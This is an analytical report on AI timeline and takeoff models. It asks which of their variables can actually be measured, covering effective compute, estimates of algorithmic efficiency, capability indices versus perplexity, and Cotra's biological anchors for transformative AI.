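# What the variables in AI timeline and takeoff models refer to, and which can be measured

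## How the models are built, and how to test what their variables mean

Timeline models are mathematical models that forecast when AI will reach a milestone, such as doing all the programming at an AI company, and takeoff models forecast how fast AI improves after that. Several models do both. Each starts from present-day values for quantities such as computing power, the efficiency of algorithms and how much AI helps researchers, and projects them forward until AI reaches the milestone.

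A reader can ask what to look at to find the value of each quantity in such a forecast. Some values can be found in a company's accounts or by counting chips. It is much less clear where to look for other quantities, and the forecast may depend heavily on them.

A single estimate can have a large effect on a forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced on 10 November that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main reason for the change was an estimate that AI now makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast. They derived it from the work of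 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Estimating the 1.7 requires choosing a measure of AI progress, comparing it with the past trend, and deciding how much of the difference to credit to AI rather than to extra chips or staff, because no instrument measures the pace of AI progress directly. Even the final arithmetic involves a choice. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed gives a factor of 1.8, while taking the 80% on a logarithmic scale gives 1.74. That difference is trivial next to METR's own range of 1.3 to 3, but the effects of the other choices are not, and a date of 2027 depends on all of them.

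### Romer's test

Economists have argued over the same question. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the growth theorist Paul Romer accused several prominent colleagues of "mathiness", writing that mixes words and symbols, as real theory does, but connects them so loosely that the meaning can shift. In Romer's account, good theory matches each word to a symbol in the equations, so that the mathematics fixes what the word means. It also connects to observation, so that someone could measure what the symbol stands for, which is called its referent.

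Romer's example of good practice was Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth. Solow tied the word "capital" to a variable in his equations, and tied that variable to figures in the national income accounts and to machines and buildings that anyone can see. Romer's bad example was "location", which Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott had introduced as a new input to production. Location has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing a person could observe. McGrattan and Prescott assumed that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population, so Romer asked whether one more 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as one more 5-year-old.

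In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt applied Romer's term to machine learning papers, including their own. One of Steinhardt's papers had discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had little bearing on the algorithm but might give an impression of depth.

Noah Smith questioned whether older growth theory passes the test. In a reply that the economist Brad DeLong quoted in Equitable Growth's *Noah Smith, Paul Romer, “Mathiness”, and Baking the Politics into the Microfoundations*, Smith granted that Solow's capital refers to structures, machines and vehicles. But these explain only part of growth, and Solow's equations put the rest into a residual, written *A*. Later theorists separated "human capital" from the residual, and Smith asked whether anyone can measure it. If not, human capital does hardly better on the test than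 location. Smith's standard was physics, where, according to Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*, people who write down an equation expect its variables to match real things they can measure.

Romer answered in *Ed Prescott is No Robert Solow, No Gary Becker* that a theory is like a map. No map is perfect, but a coherent map with little detail is better than scribble, because other people can add detail to it. Economists after Solow argued at length over how to measure capital, and their results entered the official statistics. Romer offered to bet $10,000 that no measure of location ever would.

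This answer is persuasive about human capital and the residual, but less so about capital itself. In the 1950s, Joan Robinson asked what units economists use to measure capital. Trucks and lasers can be added together only by using their prices, and those prices depend on the rate of profit, which the theory was supposed to explain. Romer dismissed Robinson's campaign as academic politics. David Henderson, in Econlib's *Did Paul Romer Just Call for a Witch Hunt*, replied that Robinson had been right and that most economists still add up capital because they find it useful. INET's *What Even Famous Mainstream Economists Miss About the Cambridge Capital Controversies* adds that Paul Samuelson, on the opposing side, conceded the point in print in 1966. So even Romer's best example is mixed, because the machines can be observed directly but their total depends on the method used to add them.

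A modest version of the test seems fair for AI forecasts. A variable doesn't need a perfect measurement, but its description should be clear enough for a reader to try to measure it, and for two readers to tell whether they disagree about it.

### The loop that most models share

The variables in most AI forecasting models sit on a loop:

> research effort → software efficiency → effective compute → share of work AI can do → research effort

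Research effort is the combined input of human researchers, AI assistants and the computing power they use for experiments. It yields better algorithms. Modellers express the gain as software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given level of capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Multiplying the two gives effective compute, in units of some reference year's algorithms:

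$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{software efficiency}$$

A developer who uses ten times as many operations as before, with algorithms three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. It is doubtful that one factor can represent every kind of algorithmic improvement (see the next section). More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the work. When that work is AI research, research effort rises and the loop starts again.

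Going round the loop does not guarantee acceleration, because ideas may get harder to find. Many modellers borrow an equation from the economics of growth to express this. In a simple form, with *S* for software efficiency and *R* for research effort:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{\,1-\beta} R$$

Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate of software efficiency, *R*/*S*^β. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces, so effort must double to keep growth steady. Progress accelerates if AI more than doubles research effort for each doubling of software efficiency, and slows if the increase is smaller. A larger β makes acceleration harder. Much of the dispute about an "intelligence explosion" is therefore about the size of β and how strongly improvements in AI increase *R*.

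The AI Futures Project, the group to which Lifland and Kokotajlo belong, traced how the main models descend from one another in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Five of them recur throughout this reference:

- Cotra's biological anchors (2020). Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a human brain, and used this to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. The median was 2050.
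- Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023). Tom Davidson combined Cotra's approach with a growth model of the whole economy, to ask how long it takes to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.
- GATE (2025). The research group Epoch AI built this model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, to simulate the economic effects of automation.
- The AI 2027 models (April 2025). Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a scenario of the coming years; the models behind it forecast when a superhuman coder arrives and how quickly superintelligence follows.
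- The AI Futures Model (December 2025, revised during 2026). The AI Futures Project's successor to the AI 2027 models covers the automation of coding, then of research as a whole, then superintelligence.

The models differ in whether and how they represent AI speeding up its own development. Cotra forecast algorithmic progress but did not model AI speeding it up. Davidson added that feedback. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI models the feedback across the whole economy. Investment buys effective compute, which automates tasks and so raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. The AI Futures Model is closer to a model of a single AI company. It focuses on software research and leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

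The models also differ in how they set the compute requirement, the effective compute at which they assume a milestone arrives. An outside quantity used to set it is called an anchor. Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI start from the brain. The AI Futures Project instead began with time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

### Parameters, sampling and substitution

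The variables on the loop change as a simulation runs, whereas a parameter, such as β, is a number that the forecaster sets beforehand. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and offers an alternative with 8. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of its parameter values and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

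Since nobody knows the right values, forecasters usually give each parameter a range, with some values more likely than others. In Monte Carlo sampling, a computer draws one value from each range, runs the model, records the date of the milestone, and repeats this many times. The resulting dates make up the forecast. Half the runs reach the milestone before the median date.

A single run using the forecaster's best guesses can give a different date from the median of many runs. Davidson's own parameter settings put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040, according to the AI Futures Project, while the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a Monte Carlo median of 2045. One reason such dates can differ is that errors do not fully cancel out, because setting a requirement too high can delay the milestone by decades, while setting it too low can bring it forward only as far as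 the present.

Monte Carlo sampling shows what follows from the forecasters' uncertainty. It doesn't test whether they chose the right ranges, and drawing ten thousand samples from a guessed range adds no evidence for the guess. The spread of results can also be enormous. In most runs of METR's simpler model, AI efficiency rises by a factor of between a thousand and ten million by 2035.

Forecasters can use later evidence by keeping only the runs that agree with it. Lifland and colleagues did this in November 2026 with the speedup factor of 1.7. In the August version of the AI Futures Model, a speedup that large by November had a probability below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three forecasters'. Among the runs that reached it, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved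 later, because runs that matched both figures showed slower growth. Filtering runs this way is a sensible way to learn from data if the figures used are sound, but if the 1.7 is wrong, it selects the wrong runs.

AI research uses both labour and computing power for experiments. AI could multiply the labour very quickly, but chips take longer to make. Whether the loop runs into a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. More exactly, it is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. Trucks and drivers have an elasticity near zero, since a second driver does little for a firm with one truck, while two brands of sugar have a very high one.

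Suppose that labour and compute carry equal weight in the usual formula, and that a company increases its research labour a hundredfold without buying more compute. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding even more labour could never take it past double. Extra labour runs into such a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1, but not when it is 1 or above. Davidson's model uses three production functions of this type, for goods and services, hardware research and software research.

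An elasticity refers to a real quantity, which economists can estimate for factories by watching how firms change their mix of workers and machines as wages change. For AI research the evidence is patchy. It comes from a handful of companies over a few years, and none of them had a hundred times more labour than its compute could support. Takeoff models are about that situation, and an elasticity estimated in ordinary conditions may not hold in it.

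### Four grades of referent

This report sorts the variables in these models into four groups by what you would have to look at to find their values. None of the modellers uses this grouping.

| Grade | What it means | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Anyone with access can read the value off data | The reading on an electricity meter |
| Convention-dependent | People can measure it, but the answer changes with the reference they choose | Inflation, which depends on the basket of goods |
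| Judged | The value is a guess about something measurable | A builder's estimate of how long a house will take |
| Model-internal | Nothing outside the model fixes the value | A character's "strength" score in a video game |

Like inflation, capital is measured by a convention. The machines are real, but, as Robinson objected, their total depends on the prices used to add them up. The resulting number can still be good evidence if everyone uses the same convention. Forecasters go wrong when they use a growth rate measured under one convention in a model that assumes another.

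A value set by judgement can change without any new measurement of the thing it describes. One input to the AI Futures Model is the time horizon an AI must have before it counts as an Automated Coder, an AI that can take over all of an AI company's coding work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo had cut the median estimate of this requirement, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because of how impressive Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was. The change may have been a good judgement, but nobody had observed an Automated Coder and measured its time horizon.

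Judged variables can be hard to tell apart from model-internal ones, and this parameter is a borderline case. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite value does. If such a value exists, three years and one year are competing estimates of it; otherwise, the parameter only sets when the program stops. Partly for this reason, they added two other anchors, revenue and the speedup that AI gives to software engineers.

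A variable's grade therefore depends on how a particular model uses it. For example, revenue is observed when a forecaster reads last year's figure from a company's accounts, but the revenue at which AI would count as having automated all coding is judged.

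## Effective compute

Effective compute, as defined above, is training compute multiplied by software efficiency:

$$E = C \times S$$

*C* is a count of arithmetic operations, whereas *S* is whatever improvement remains after the forecaster accounts for *C*.

### Counting training compute

For a language model, a simple formula approximates the count:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer can look up both figures, but outsiders have to estimate them from clues such as the number of chips unless the developer publishes them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a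 year, and would be roughly 3,000 times larger by 2030 if that continued.

People can still disagree about what to include in *C*. A small model may learn from text that a larger model wrote, so part of the computation behind its abilities happened outside its own training. The formula also leaves out the computing power used for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. But two people with the same company records and the same rules for what to count would calculate nearly the same *C*, so it is an observed variable.

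### Software efficiency as a remainder

Software efficiency, like the residual in Solow's theory of growth, includes everything the calculation leaves out. In AI, that means things like new designs, better data, tuning for a particular test, and any mistakes in the estimate of *C*.

Estimates of how fast *S* grows vary widely. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year. Over three years, that range compounds to between 27 and 216,000.

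Some of the disagreement comes from treating *S* as one number for the whole industry. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, divided the remainder into parts. For 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times. Even within a company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on a mathematics test.

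Estimates of growth from the same data also vary. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could reach a score of 15%, after adjusting for guesses. They found that the compute required had fallen 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. So a forecaster who wants the growth of *S* over roughly two years could use 7.5 for typical models, 50 for the most efficient models from major developers, or nearly 8,000 for the most efficient models from any developer.

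Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute and only a modest share to algorithms. That result deserves some caution because the compute behind the top-scoring model in their data grew about 5,000-fold, whereas fivefold annual growth gives only 25-fold in two years. The larger increase is probably partly due to the best early model in their data being a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although the stronger GPT-4 came out in the same period.

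### The 22,000-fold estimate and its correction

The best-known estimate of *S* over a longer period came from Anson Ho and others in 2024. They analysed hundreds of past language models and concluded that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their yardstick was loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so that lower is better. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, restates their equation, here with some letters changed:

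$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{(N q_N)^{a}} + \frac{B}{(D q_D)^{d}}$$

*L* is the loss, and *L*₀ is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponents *a* and *d* determine how quickly loss falls as parameters and data increase. The factors *q* measure how efficiently the model uses its parameters and data. Ho's team assumed that both factors grow exponentially with the calendar date, and the fitted growth rates give the rate of algorithmic progress.

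On this assumption, every company has equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill objects that algorithms differ between companies, and that companies decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data, and its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If companies with better algorithms instead use less data because they need less, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether a moderate correlation was positive or negative.

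Whitfill also roughly estimated the size of the error. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put the data exponent *d* at about 0.37, but the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. Ho's team in effect divided the yearly improvement by this exponent to get the rate of progress, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Because growth compounds, dividing the whole estimated rate by nine would reduce the total from 22,000 to about 3. Whitfill calls the figure a first pass, notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and leaves open even the direction of the bias. A total of 3 is also too low to fit the experiments described next.

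### Why one multiplier is not enough

A researcher can avoid the selection problem by training models with old and new algorithms and comparing them. The result is a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that *A* is an old method, *A′* is a new one, and *C* is the compute that a developer spends on the old one. The gain is the function *f*(*C*) for which

$$\text{performance of } A' \text{ with } \frac{C}{f(C)} = \text{performance of } A \text{ with } C$$

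If the old method needs 10¹⁸ operations to reach a given loss and the new one needs 10¹⁷, then *f*(10¹⁸) is 10. Most earlier work reported a single multiplier, which is enough only if *f* is the same at every scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether it does. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time to measure how much it contributes. In a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, they varied the activation function, the way of encoding word order, the normalisation, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. For each version they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain in compute efficiency.

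The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with a transformer, predicts a total of 21.7, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9 when they made all the changes at once. Forecasters who combine improvements from separate papers can therefore easily overestimate *S*. Even with generous figures from other studies for better data, better tokenisers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), the total at this scale came to about 76, far short of 22,000.

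To see whether scale could explain the gap, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a memory forward, whereas a transformer can relate all the words in a passage to each other directly. After subtracting an unavoidable loss of 1.9, they fitted these curves:

$$\text{LSTM: } 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad\qquad \text{transformer: } 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

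The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. At a loss threshold of 3.4 (again with the 1.9 subtracted), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At the more demanding threshold of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM therefore depends on the loss threshold and has no single value.

The gain grows with compute because the transformer has a larger scaling exponent (0.093) than the LSTM (0.067). Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives an *f*(*C*) proportional to *C* raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The gains from most other changes didn't grow like this. A transformer with early components had almost the same exponent as a modern one, and so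 did one with an older optimiser.

The other scale-dependent change was a better rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and data. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended using a larger budget mostly to add parameters. With ten times the compute, its rule gives about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper found that both should grow equally, by a little over three times each. The two rules give similar results for small models and diverge for large ones.

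Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute budgets of 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better division between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| All the changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. The estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the total. Better data and many small innovations could account for the difference, as could errors in the extrapolation.

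The experiments used up to roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so applying their results to the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² means extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than the fitted one, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence of how large that advantage was in 2023. They also leave out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023.

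When an algorithm's efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm the forecaster compares it against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts transformer each year, using the same algorithms but more compute. The model's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale. But the model is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so its efficiency does not grow when measured against that baseline.

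This makes *S* depend on convention. It also weakens the formula *E* = *C* × *S*, which is most useful when the two factors can change independently. Gundlach and colleagues cite AI 2027 and GATE as forecasts that assume efficiency grows smoothly whatever the level of compute. If *S* has grown partly because *C* has grown, it is unsafe to extend its past trend to a scenario where the chip supply slows.

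Scale dependence can also favour faster forecasts. A company that already has a lot of compute would gain a large benefit immediately if it discovered another improvement like the transformer. But its researchers might overlook such an improvement in small experiments, where the benefit would be modest.

### Efficiency on a scale of capability

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, while forecasters mostly care about what it can do. Benchmarks, or standard tests, come closer to that, but the best models soon score near 100% on any one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one long scale. They assumed that each model *m* has a single capability, θ, and each benchmark *b* a single difficulty, δ:

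$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(\theta_m - \delta_b)\big)$$

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability θ equals a benchmark's difficulty δ scores 50%. The fitted values of θ, δ and α are those that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models. Two models can then be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

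Only the differences between capabilities and difficulties affect the predicted scores, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and fixed the unit by setting that test's slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

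To separate software from compute, they assumed a straight-line relationship between capability and the logarithm of training compute:

$$\theta = k \ln C + b$$

*k* is how much capability rises with extra compute when the algorithms stay the same, and *b* rises as algorithms improve. Estimating *k* requires models of different sizes trained in the same way. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, and the average *k* across them was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, which means the compute needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year.

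This figure is very uncertain. LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Following the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable models, raises the central estimate to 9. Ho and colleagues also had too little data to test whether the rate is the same at every scale, so they assumed that it is. The LSTM experiments contradict this assumption.

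Epoch AI publishes a continually updated version of this scale, rescaled to be easier to read, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In 2026 it switched to a Bayesian model to estimate uncertainty better (Barry, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). In Epoch's analysis, the best score has risen by 16.6 points a year (Ivanov, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in progress to April 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

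### A referent or a new name?

The Rosetta Stone equation connects the index directly to effective compute. It can be rewritten as

$$\theta = k \ln\left(C \times e^{b/k}\right) = k \ln E$$

with *S* equal to *e* raised to the power *b*/*k*. Effective compute is then the capability score in different units, and *k* is the exchange rate between them. Nobody knows this rate well. With a *k* of 0.20, from LLaMA 2, a rise of 0.55 units a year means that effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. With the 0.12 from LLaMA 3.1, the same scores imply growth of nearly 100-fold.

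Software efficiency compares the compute needed to reach equal capability, so effective compute is undefined until someone chooses a measure of capability. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this in its August 2026 update and added that the idea of training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Its website now shows ECI by default instead of effective compute.

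They convert one into the other with an affine transformation, which multiplies by one constant and adds another:

$$\text{ECI} = m \log E + c$$

*m* and *c* were chosen so that the model's effective compute in August corresponded to the current ECI of 161, and its growth rate to the current ECI growth of 15 points a year.

This is an improvement in one respect, because anyone can look up the ECI of the best AI system but not its effective compute. If the model projects that the logarithm of effective compute will soon grow twice as fast, the ECI should rise by 30 points a year, and readers can check whether it does.

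Otherwise, the conversion only relabels the axis of the graph and leaves the model's equations unchanged. A straight line with two adjustable constants can match the present level and slope of any steadily rising quantity, so the match in August is no evidence that effective compute and ECI are the same thing. Nobody can test the straight line by plotting ECI against measured effective compute, because measuring *S* already requires a capability scale such as ECI.

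A developer could test the exchange rate by training models of several sizes from one recipe and checking whether each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The public evidence in the Rosetta Stone paper covers three families of four models each, and their slopes differ. A company could test this much better with its own training runs.

ECI depends on conventions, such as what counts as one benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though no model had changed. A single score also leaves out differences between developers. Claude models, for example, did better than their capability scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

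ECI therefore gives effective compute a referent over the range of existing models, though that referent depends on convention. A milestone may lie well above any score so far, where the straight line is an assumption. The AI Futures Project can state such a milestone in ECI points, but readers still wouldn't know what an AI with that score could do.

### Perplexity as an alternative yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how to measure capability. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity. He wanted a shared measure on which companies could base safety limits. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

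Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

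Pachocki argues that many modern AI techniques draw on abilities that come from this one process, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76.

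Loss is an attractive basis for measuring effective compute. Both the 22,000-fold estimate and the LSTM experiments already use it to define equal performance. It has also remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 paper gave the earlier rule for dividing compute and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal capability index, which applies the Rosetta Stone method to internal and external benchmarks, according to the reference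 page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. Judging by loss, GPT-4.5 has more effective compute than o3, but the index puts o3 ahead. This is a bigger problem for treating effective compute as a single quantity, because the choice of measure changes the order of the models as well as the distance between them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly have nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

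Estimated growth over time also depends on which measure defines *E*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal from GPT-5.3 onward. A forecaster who used this loss to define *E* would conclude that effective compute at OpenAI barely grew from 2023 to late 2025, whereas Epoch's index accelerated during those years.

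Comparing losses between companies is harder still. oaoage reports that each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Mowshowitz adds that the loss depends on the tokeniser and dataset, and relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit, because companies could shift the number by changing how they arrange training or format the test, and because a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

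Researchers can remove much of the comparison problem for models with downloadable weights by testing every model on the same text. Vladimir Ivanov did this with 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using text written after all of their training data ended. He predicted each model's ECI from its release date and its base model's perplexity, adjusted for differences between tokenisers. At a fixed perplexity, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52%, range 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in perplexity. Using code, web text or other material for the test made little difference.

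The sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If it does, forecasters can't combine a growth rate for *S* from studies of loss with a milestone stated in ECI, because that rate would omit roughly half of the recent progress towards the milestone.

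## Estimating the compute that transformative AI would need from brains and text

To predict when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster needs to know how fast AI is approaching it, which the growth of effective compute indicates, and how far away it is. Many models express that distance as a compute requirement.

Nobody can observe how much training compute transformative AI requires until a developer has built it, and even then we would learn only an upper bound. If a company trained transformative AI with 10²⁹ operations, we would know that 10²⁹ was enough, but not whether 10²⁷ would have been.

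The milestone is also hard to recognise. The usual definition of transformative AI compares its impact to that of the Industrial Revolution, and historians disagree about when that began, though Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* calls transformative AI "well-defined". Cotra meant a rise in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Statisticians could measure that, but only after companies had put the AI to work. Epoch AI instead counts any AI that would have such an impact if people deployed it widely. By that definition, transformative AI could exist for years before it showed up in the growth figures, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it had arrived.

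### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute training transformative AI would take with the algorithms of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to work out how to use that compute.

The calculation starts with the human brain, which has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Those figures come from biology, but converting them into arithmetic operations requires a convention for how many operations to count per signal. Cotra took 10¹⁵ operations per second as the central estimate for the brain. She then made a judgement, assuming that transformative AI would need ten times as many because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than brains.

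To estimate the network's size, Cotra assumed that it would perform about 30 operations per second for each parameter, roughly in line with existing networks. A network running at 10¹⁶ operations per second would then have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

Training compute follows from a simple product:

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times n$$

*F* is the number of operations per second of experience, *H* is the length of experience in one training example (the "effective horizon"), and *n* is the number of examples. Cotra estimated *n* by extrapolating from much smaller models. To see how much *H* matters, suppose the network needs one example for each of its 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × (3 × 10¹⁴) = 3 × 10³⁰ operations. If each lasts a year, it takes about 10³⁸.

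Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A short horizon might be enough if AI can learn mostly by predicting what comes next, but a long one might be necessary if it has to practise skills whose results take months to appear.

Three other anchors avoid some of these steps. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ operations per second by the billion seconds it takes to reach age 32, which gives 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", because AI learns from far more data than a child does. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10²¹ animals alive at a time, each about as complex as a nematode worm and performing 10⁴ operations per second. That comes to 10⁴¹ operations over 10¹⁶ seconds. The genome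 anchor keeps the brain-based running speed but assumes the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

Cotra then gave each hypothesis a weight:

| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, times 1,000 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
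| Genome | Brain-level computation with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with examples lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10% |
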